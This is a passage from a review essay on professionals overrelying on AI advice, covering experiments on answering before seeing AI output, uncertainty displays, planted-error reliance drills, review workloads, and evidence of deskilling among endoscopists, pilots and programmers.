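Wrong advice is much rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of the systems hospitals use, and that the readings in Dratsch's study had no consequences for patients. He classes the evidence that wrong advice harms doctors' performance as a "signal" from single or limited studies. But he warns that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom harm, so weak evidence of harm doesn't show that the tools are safe.

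How often a tool errs affects the total harm more than it affects what happens when it errs. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right 82.3 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would be about 71 per cent if 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, and about 80 per cent if 5 per cent were wrong. The second figure is close to their accuracy with perfect advice, so their hospital might not see a problem in its statistics, even though they would still fail on more than half of the images where the AI erred.

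Experiments might understate or overstate how often experts miss errors in real work. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes may become suspicious, while someone who has seen a tool be right for months may stop checking, as the recruiters with the better AI seem to have done. An experiment with many planted errors could therefore understate overreliance. But online workers paid a few pence for each right answer have less reason to check than a doctor with a patient or a lawyer with a client, so experiments on them could overstate it.

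It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A firm that wants to measure how much risk its tool adds could include some cases in which the wrong advice comes from a colleague.

Much of this evidence comes from medicine, where cases with known answers are easier to find, and most of it involves images or short written cases. A lawyer reviewing a forty-page contract has more time than a radiologist reading a mammogram, but far more places to miss something. A firm can come closest to ordinary conditions by adding a few closed contracts, each with altered tool output, to its lawyers' normal work. It would tell the lawyers beforehand that tests happen, but not which contracts are tests, and it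 would withdraw each test contract before anyone could send it to a client.

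## Getting experts to check

Making the tool's work easier to check helps only if somebody checks it. Designers and managers have tried to get experts to check by making them think before they see the tool's answer, showing them how sure the tool is, training them, and planting errors for them to find.

### Answering before seeing the tool's output

A lawyer who writes down an acceptable liability limit before the tool proposes six months can compare the proposal with that limit. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures like this, which interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision and make the person reason.

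In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and one in four was wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to click a button to get it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

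When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the forced-thinking groups. Forced thinking raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so forced thinking recovered only about half of the loss. The three versions of forced thinking did not clearly differ.

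Forced thinking made no clear difference to accuracy over all the meals, counting both right and wrong suggestions (57 per cent against 56). Judging by the averages, people's accuracy fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. Forced thinking therefore suits work in which accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

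Participants rated the forced-thinking versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy mental effort gained more on the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Other people's rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a clear gain. Both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient.

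The best test with professionals gave a less encouraging result for answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own analysis of the case, compare it with the physician's and criticise both. The researchers randomised whether the physician or the AI gave an opinion first.

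| Who diagnosed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's summary) |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. This is compatible with the experiment with meals, because GPT-4 scored well above the unaided physicians and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who were swayed by the AI usually did better. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion.

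The trial also exposed a fault in the tool's design. Physicians who answered before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when they were included in the prompt, and 3 per cent of the time when they were not. A physician could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. The software should withhold the expert's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

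An agent's task may have no single answer to write down first, but many agents show a plan before they start. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who had to say what would happen if a step changed, but neither group clearly did better than people who got no questions. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without questions. This conflicts with the paper's averages, so designers should not rely on this result. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful than the assumptions questions, although the what-if questions were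 less effective.

### Showing how sure the tool is

If a tool could flag its doubtful answers, an expert could check those and skim the rest. Kim, Liao and colleagues found in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) that people answering medical questions followed wrong answers less often, and were more accurate, when the model expressed uncertainty. First-person statements such as "I'm not sure, but" worked better than impersonal ones.

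Numbers and colours that show uncertainty have done less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw it marked for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or for each word, with doubtful words shaded red.

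| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the model. Showing uncertainty for each step left agreement unchanged but led people to check less. They opened the model's links on 32 per cent of questions, down from 56 per cent, and searched the web on 25 per cent, down from 34. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people judged the answer by the display instead of looking for outside evidence. In a contract tool, a neat diagram of confidence scores could lead a lawyer not to open the schedule.

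A confidence display is also only as reliable as the score it shows. Language models often remain confident when they are wrong. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that after a misleading hint from an apparent authority, models reported about the same confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

A signal from outside the model has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour came from the average rating given by three language models from different families. These physicians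 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The three models may also miss the same error, which would produce a green light for a wrong recommendation.

A tool can also withhold doubtful advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Rajpurkar proposed showing clinicians the AI's advice only when the clinicians are unsure. In a study of radiologists, advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made performance worse.

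### Warnings and training

Most AI products warn users that the model can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. But users who know that a model makes mistakes may still not know which answers are wrong. Many participants in the medical-question experiment said they knew AI could be wrong, and some had caught it making mistakes before. Those who saw no uncertainty display still agreed with about half of the wrong answers.

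Training goes further than a warning but has a similar weakness. Flawed suggestions still misled the trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and trained Boston Consulting Group consultants did worse than untrained ones on the task beyond GPT-4's abilities. Training may still help people get more from a good tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from a language model when they also learn how these models work.

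General lessons seem to lose their effect by the time people make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures used during the decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. If a firm does train its lawyers, it should probably use the tool's own mistakes. An hour spent on ten contracts in which the tool missed a schedule or misread a cap would show lawyers what to look for, while a lecture on hallucination would mostly make them uneasy.

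### Planting errors and telling people what they missed

Airports have a more direct method, in which an X-ray machine can add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Soon after passing or stopping the bag, the screener is told that the weapon was not there. Real weapons are so rare that a screener could otherwise go months without finding one or learning of a miss.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed testing whether people catch errors in AI advice, much as companies test their staff with fake scam emails. The organisation would insert a subtle but serious error into the tool's output, without announcing when, and see whether the user rejects it. Someone who misses it would get a warning, then a course if they keep missing errors. If many people miss them, the organisation would change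 the work or withdraw the tool.

A language model can write the planted errors. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation, and it attributed a characteristic heart sound to the wrong heart defect. Somebody should still approve and log each planted error so that the organisation can find and remove them all.

The danger of planting errors is that one could reach real work. Suppose a contract tool produces 5,000 outputs a year, 100 of them wrong, and lawyers catch half of the wrong ones. The firm plants errors in 250 of the correct outputs and immediately tells lawyers which planted errors they missed.

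1. Lawyers now meet an error in about one output in 14, where they used to meet one in 50.
2. If that raises their catch rate to 70 per cent, 30 real errors get through in place of 50.
3. Lawyers also miss 75 of the planted errors. If the software fails to remove one in 100 of these, fewer than one a year reaches a client.
4. If removal depends on a busy colleague's memory and fails for more than 20 of the 75, the drills do more harm than good.

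The software should therefore keep the sound version of the clause, restore it as soon as the lawyer decides, and block the file from leaving the firm until then. These safeguards still fail if a lawyer copies the bad clause into an email. Hunter and colleagues would confine drills to a training environment wherever a mistake could be catastrophic, such as in the control of nuclear weapons. In a hospital, a manager could schedule drills to avoid emergencies, or doctors could be allowed to suspend them.

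Drills may also make staff anxious about being tricked, or lead them to reject sound advice or turn to an outside AI system that nobody monitors. A catch rate does not show these effects. A firm should count wrongly rejected outputs as well as missed errors, and Hunter and colleagues recommend a conversation after each drill. They propose the drills but do not test them, so the catch rates in the example are guesses. The case for trying drills rests on airport practice and on evidence that people work better with AI when they learn which answers were right.

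### When one expert supervises many outputs

Even a motivated, well-trained lawyer needs time to check the work. If a lawyer has to approve 120 outputs in an eight-hour day, that leaves four minutes for each, without a break. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all of them would take 20 hours.

Ten minutes per case is realistic for difficult work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first still spent an average of ten and a half minutes on each case. At that pace, a physician could complete about 45 cases in eight hours.

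People who lack time tend to trust the tool and stop checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes trust as a substitute for checking when users are uncertain, hurried or mentally overloaded. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, says that users defer to a tool more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that juniors and non-specialists accept more wrong output. A junior with a heavy quota of difficult outputs to check faces all of these conditions.

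The lawyer with 120 outputs could spend the day in several ways. Suppose six outputs are wrong, a four-minute skim catches 30 per cent of errors, and a ten-minute check catches 80 per cent.

| Approach | Outputs checked | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 120 | 1.8 |
| Check a random 48 properly | 48 | 1.9 |
| Check the 48 riskiest properly, which contain four of the errors | 48 | 3.2 |
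| Check everything properly, with two and a half lawyers | 120 | 4.8 |

Skimming all 120 outputs catches about as many errors as checking 48 properly and leaving 72 unread, but it produces 120 approvals. A client or manager will reasonably take each one to mean that a lawyer has checked the work. Checking the riskiest 48 is much better, as long as the firm has tested how it chooses them and marks the other 72 as unchecked.

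A lawyer who is personally answerable for each output has a stronger reason to check it, but still has only 480 minutes in the working day. The lawyer may refuse the quota, work late, or sign outputs without a proper check and hope they are right. A manager who sets a quota of 120 has in effect decided that most of the work will go out without a proper check, and should answer for that decision.

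### Whether the extra effort pays

An obvious objection is that extra steps use up the time that firms buy AI tools to save, so users will skip them or have them switched off. There is some evidence for this even under supervision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first departed from the procedure on at least one case, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. Among physicians who followed it, answering first added 92 seconds per case, or about 15 per cent. Doctors already override many of the alerts in prescribing software. The experiments on forced thinking and confidence displays took at most about an hour, so they cannot show whether users would still answer first after six months.

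Much of the friction is avoidable. Before seeing the tool's advice, a lawyer could type only the lowest liability limit the client should accept instead of drafting a full opinion. The tool could ask for the lawyer's view first on liability and data loss, but not on the address for notices.

Whether the remaining effort pays depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many more errors people catch, and what each error costs. Call the tool's error rate e, the additional share of errors caught g, the loss from a missed error L, and the extra time per output f, with L and f both in minutes. The step pays if

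**e × g × L > f**

Suppose answering first takes a minute and a half and catches an additional 20 per cent of the tool's errors, close to the gain in the experiment with meals.

| Tool's error rate | Loss per missed error at which the step breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75 minutes |
| 5% | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 12.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 125 hours |

The rule doesn't count good answers that people reject because they have already committed to another. If the step makes a lawyer reject one more good output in every hundred, and each rejection wastes half an hour, the step adds an average of 0.3 minutes per output.

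A missed exclusion of liability can easily cost a company more than 125 hours of a lawyer's time, so checking can be worthwhile even when the tool is very accurate. But few people stay alert when errors are rare. If one output in 1,000 contains an error, a lawyer who checks 48 a day will come across one about once a month. Planting errors or thoroughly checking a small sample is then a better use of time than asking for more care on every output.

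None of these measures helps a reviewer who could not recognise the error even with unlimited time. A commercial lawyer may study a wrong tax clause for an hour and still approve it. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) point out that forced thinking relies on people knowing when they have left their own field, and that professionals often do not know, because a neighbouring field looks familiar. They propose that the tool keep a profile of what each user is competent to judge. With the profile of a computing specialist, their system intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. They tested it only on language models, so it is unknown whether the interventions would make people more careful. A firm can get the same protection more simply by sending the tax clause to a tax lawyer.

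## Keeping the expert's skill

A firm that sends a difficult tax clause to its tax lawyer assumes that the lawyer can still judge it unaided. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice this judgement depends on. Researchers have since looked for a loss of skill among doctors, programmers and other people who use AI, and have found it in some cases but not others.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

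Deskilling covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. But a lawyer who overlooks a missing exception when the tool is off may still have the skill and be reading less carefully because they are used to the tool finding such gaps. These three causes can produce the same mistake, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | How it would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Unaided work is worse than the same person's earlier work, and stays worse when they try hard | Practice and retraining |
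| Skill never acquired | Unaided work is worse than that of colleagues who trained without the tool | Teaching |
| Lower effort | Unaided work improves as soon as the person takes more care | Different habits, incentives or workload |

To distinguish lost skill from lower effort, researchers need to measure how experts perform without the tool, both before it is introduced and after it is removed, but few studies have both measurements.

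### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths. As part of a trial, the centres then switched the tool on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

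| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the tool arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall on days without AI is unlikely to be due to chance (interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even on days with AI, the doctors did no better than before the tool arrived. Across all days after it arrived, the rate was 24 per cent.

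The result also casts doubt on some of the evidence for such tools. A trial that started after the tool arrived would have compared 25.3 with 22.4 per cent and attributed a gain of about three points to the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to it.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from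 their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those centres had been lucky in the months beforehand. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

Osmani also questioned whether doctors with so much experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result too, and Fortune (2025) reported that he attributed it partly to overreliance. There is some evidence of changed habits. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on. They suspected doctors were waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching.

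A Norwegian trial came closer to separating habit from skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

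| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group did clearly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

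Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Lower effort explains both results better than lost skill does, because removing the tool does not restore a lost skill but may lead a doctor who has been searching less carefully to search properly again.

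The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. It does not rule out a lasting fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady for three years after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at it improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", though doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. A hospital has reason to expect worse results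 on days when the AI is off, but nobody has shown that doctors have lost the skill.

### Longer use, in other professions

The clearest case of lost skill involves older software. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When their employer stopped using it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, so taking more care would not have helped them.

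In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a hospital system's first year with an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists and 12 physicists. Early on, planning became 15 per cent faster and clinicians reported more confidence. After a few months, some clinicians began to worry. "My intuition is rusting," said one experienced specialist, who also admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another accepted suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them.

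Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of judgement "intuition rust", and report that clinicians' manual skills declined too. Their evidence comes from 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. These methods are good at detecting changes that speed and quality figures miss, but they do not measure how much worse anyone's unaided plans became. Approving too quickly could also reflect less effort rather than lost skill. The clinicians' remarks are best treated as an early warning that a hospital should follow up with a test.

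Pilots have worked with automation longer than any of these groups. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

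Hand skills can also weaken. In their reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers cite later aviation research, *Flying the needles* (2016), as evidence that heavy automation weakens manual flying. But Casner's result is more worrying for lawyers and programmers, because nearly all their work is the kind the pilots found hard.

### Learning with the tool from the start

A novice has no earlier skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers randomly assigned half to use an AI assistant as well. Scientific American reports that the engineers with AI then scored 50 per cent on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions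 about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reports that, among the engineers who used the assistant, those who delegated the coding learned least. Those who stayed mentally engaged learned more, but still less than the group without AI. People choose how they use a tool, so the engaged users may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz covered one task, so it doesn't measure how a year of such work would affect a programmer.

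Caosun and Aral cite an experiment in which students who studied with ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who studied without it. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, searching and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, AI had replaced senior colleagues as the source of answers about how to write something or which software library to choose. Juniors may get those answers faster, but senior colleagues lose a chance to notice what a junior has not understood.

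*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find people perform better while using AI but are no more skilled afterwards, and sometimes less, with results that vary widely depending on how they use the tool. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and the usage data companies collect from huge numbers of people show only what those people produced.

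Some AI tools seem to help trainees learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result. Still, trainees plausibly learn more from a detection tool than from a coding assistant, which leaves them nothing to work out when it writes the whole function. When a detection tool marks a polyp, the trainee sees at once what a polyp looks like and still has to examine and remove it.

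### A model of output and skill

Even if a tool does erode skill, it may add enough to make up for the loss. Caosun and Aral, both at MIT, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. Call the worker's skill S and the share of the work done with AI u, so that a worker without AI produces S. With AI,

**output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u**

The first part is what the worker still does unaided, and the second is what the worker produces with AI. In the second part, α is what the tool contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β, because a new associate gets nearly as much from the tool as a senior partner. Advising a client on strategy has a low α and a high β, because the tool is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The last term, γ, reduces the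 value of each further increase in AI use, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Skill grows with unaided work and fades with AI use. If full skill is 1, then

**yearly change in skill = κ × (1 − u) × (1 − S) − κ × u × S = κ × (1 − u − S)**

where κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Skill stops changing when S = 1 − u, so someone who does half the work with AI ends up with half of their full skill.

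Whoever decides how much AI to use also has a discount rate, δ, which measures how much less they value output for each year they wait for it. In this example, β = γ = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and α = 1.

1. When β is 1, the best usage is (α − κ/(δ + κ)) / 2γ. Here that is (1 − 0.75)/2, or 0.125, so the worker does an eighth of the work with AI.
2. With these values, output simplifies to S + u − u². On the first day S is still 1, so output rises from 1.00 to about 1.11.
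3. Skill then falls towards 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.
4. Output falls with it and settles at about 0.98, below the 1.00 that the worker would have produced by never adopting the tool.

Output stays above 1.00 for almost seven years. Because early gains count for more than later losses, all future output is worth 10.16 with the tool and 10.00 without it. A decision-maker who foresees the decline perfectly will therefore still adopt the tool. Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when the worker would have been better off over a lifetime without the tool, which can happen if somebody else decides whether to adopt it.

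The outcome depends heavily on α, as the table shows for the same values of everything else.

| α | Best usage | Output at first | Skill in the long run | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.625 | 1.05 |

Adoption lowers long-run output only when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. The loss is largest at α = 1, where it is still under 2 per cent. Above 1.25, the tool adds so much that output stays permanently higher, even though the worker loses more skill. Adoption also has better results in the model when people relearn quickly and when β is high, because a high β means that more skilled workers gain more from the tool. Caosun and Aral give experienced doctors using diagnostic AI as an example of lasting benefit, and entry-level financial analysis with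 AI drafting as an example of lasting loss.

Impatience makes a loss more likely. With a discount rate of 0.33, which Caosun and Aral use for a manager who expects to stay three years, the range of α that leads to a loss widens to about 0.48 to 1.52. In another of their examples, with a tool that depends more on skill, such a manager sets usage at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The manager chooses higher usage because they will leave before most of the decline in skill, which stays with the worker.

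These results follow from the assumptions, and Caosun and Aral chose the numbers for illustration. The most important assumption is that using AI always reduces practice and never teaches anything, which rules out the kind of training that Orzeszko and colleagues describe. The model also has only one skill, so a programmer who writes less code but gets better at designing systems counts as having declined. It assumes that skill falls in direct proportion to AI use, which is much too pessimistic for some skills, since Casner's pilots kept most of their hand-flying ability with little practice. But the model also leaves out days when the tool fails and cases in which the worker misses its errors, and both would make losing skill more harmful.

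### When a skill no longer matters

People have given up many skills without regret, and some doctors expect the same to happen with AI. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio. Chehade used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen to fix a complication. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

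van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, endoscopists can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. That would be a good exchange if it happened. The Polish figures give no sign of it, since detection was no higher with AI than it had been before, but they cover only the first three months.

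Both arguments depend on the tool being available when needed. Chehade's surgeons could do without open surgery only once newer methods could handle the complications. Until then, a patient with a complication still needed a surgeon who could perform open surgery. Hospitals can also lose their AI suddenly. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could leave doctors performing worse than before they had AI.

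In the model with α = 1.5, the worker eventually produces 1.05 with the tool and 0.625 without it. If the tool is missing for more than about one working day in nine, average output falls below the 1.00 the worker would produce by never adopting it. This calculation ignores the practice the worker would get during outages. Average output is also the wrong measure where one bad day can kill someone. An endoscopist with a sedated patient cannot wait for the tool to work again, whereas a law firm can usually postpone a contract review.

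Somebody must also be able to tell whether the tool is right. This hardly matters with a calculator because it is so reliable, but a tool that drafts contracts is less reliable. The lawyer who can spot a missing exception in its draft is usually one who could have written the clause. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers' skills suffered most in finding errors.

Not everyone has to keep the skill, however. A hospital can judge a detection tool by counting the cancers that appear after a clear colonoscopy, even if few of its doctors could match the tool. A firm could keep a small group of lawyers who regularly review contracts by hand and check samples of the tool's work, but it would need a way to train their successors.

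### Scheduled work without the tool

The most common proposal is to have experts work without AI from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice" in routine work or in simulation. Caosun and Aral compare this to pilots flying by hand between automated flights.

An industry can make practice compulsory. American airline pilots, for example, may not fly passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, after finding more errors in manual flying. But Casner's findings suggest that practising take-offs and landings will not maintain the skills most at risk, such as navigating without the map. A law firm could make the same mistake by having its lawyers practise drafting clauses when they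 are losing the ability to notice missing ones.

In the Polish study, doctors did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies with the AI switched off after it was introduced. That is far more unaided work than anyone proposes, yet their detection on those days still fell, so days without the tool are not enough to preserve skill. The doctors may also have needed feedback on what they missed, or a reason to treat those days as practice.

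A contract tool could give lawyers feedback if they reviewed every tenth contract by hand and then had the tool list what they overlooked. If an unaided review takes 60 minutes and a checked review with the tool takes 29, this would raise the average time per contract from 29 minutes to about 32. The tool will miss things too, so a colleague should sometimes go through both reviews. Nobody has tested whether such a schedule preserves skill in people who use AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

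### Starting trainees without it

Caosun and Aral's model gives a strong reason to keep some tools away from beginners. When β is well below 1, a tool helps the least skilled workers most, so they use it most and practise least. In one version of the model, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 end up with none, while those who start above that reach 5. A tool that looks ideal for juniors could therefore stop them from becoming seniors. This result is purely mathematical, and no study has followed real trainees for long enough to test it.

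Shen and Tamkin's results support a less drastic approach, in which novices do a new kind of task themselves before an assistant does it for them. The colonoscopy studies suggest there is less need to withhold a tool that only points things out, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI and were no worse after losing it. A firm could let a trainee lawyer use the finding tool early but withhold the editing tool until the trainee passes a test in reviewing contracts alone, which is a better condition for access than a fixed number of months.

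Trainees can also attempt the work before seeing the tool's version. Caosun and Aral, for example, suggest that law associates draft their own analysis first. This takes longer, and a trainee whose promotion depends on the number of contracts finished will be tempted to skip it. Caosun and Aral therefore recommend judging juniors more on what they can do and less on how much they produce.

### Testing unaided skill

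Output figures cannot show a loss of skill, because the tool keeps the figures high. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track results with and without AI separately, but a decline takes a long time to detect from routine work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. A large department could collect that many, but it could not draw conclusions about one doctor.

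Cases with known answers are a faster way to test unaided skill, because every case can contain something to find. A law firm can reuse the closed contracts it uses to measure overreliance, with the tool switched off. Twenty contracts with five agreed problems each give every lawyer 100 problems to find. The firm should run the test before it introduces the tool, so that it has a baseline for later results. It should also tell lawyers when they are being tested. If a lawyer does well on an announced test but worse on unaided work that wasn't announced as a test, lower effort is a likelier explanation than lost skill. If a lawyer who used to do well does badly on both, the firm should offer retraining.

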